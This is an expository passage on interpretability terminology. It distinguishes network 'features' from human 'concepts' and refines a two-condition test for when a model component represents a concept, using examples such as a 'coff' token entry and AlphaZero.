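Another compromise is to use "feature" for whatever a network represents and uses, and "concept" only for what people grasp. Researchers can then investigate how the two are related. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* uses a test from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2026), who sets two conditions for a part of a model to represent a human concept. The part must activate when the input contains an instance of the concept, and manipulating the part must change the role the concept plays in the model's prediction. For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer solve simple sums without it.

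Taken literally, the first condition is too easy to meet. The entry that responds to "coff" activates for coffee, and the supposed climate change entry, which is almost always active, would activate for nearly every concept. The condition should also require the part to stay inactive when the concept is absent. The second condition excludes some of these cases, but it does not exclude the "coff" entry if suppressing that entry makes the model avoid the word "coffee".

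With that correction, the proposal keeps most of what each side wants. Faint patterns in photographs can be features of a classifier before anyone understands them. An explanation for a patient can be limited to concepts. The claim that most features match concepts could also turn out to be false, whereas under the human-concept definition it is automatically true.

It makes more sense for the audience to determine whether a feature matches a human concept than whether it counts as a feature at all. When a grandmaster learns one of AlphaZero's features, she gains a concept and nothing in AlphaZero changes. Researchers would still need to say whose concepts they mean and when, just as a doctor who calls a disease "unknown" means unknown to medicine at the time.

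The main obstacle to adopting the distinction is that people already use the two words differently. For Chalmers, "concepts" are the contents that a system itself uses, and Barez and colleagues at one point define the two words almost the other way round. A paper that adopts the distinction will have to define both words, and readers will have to check the definitions before comparing its results with other papers'.
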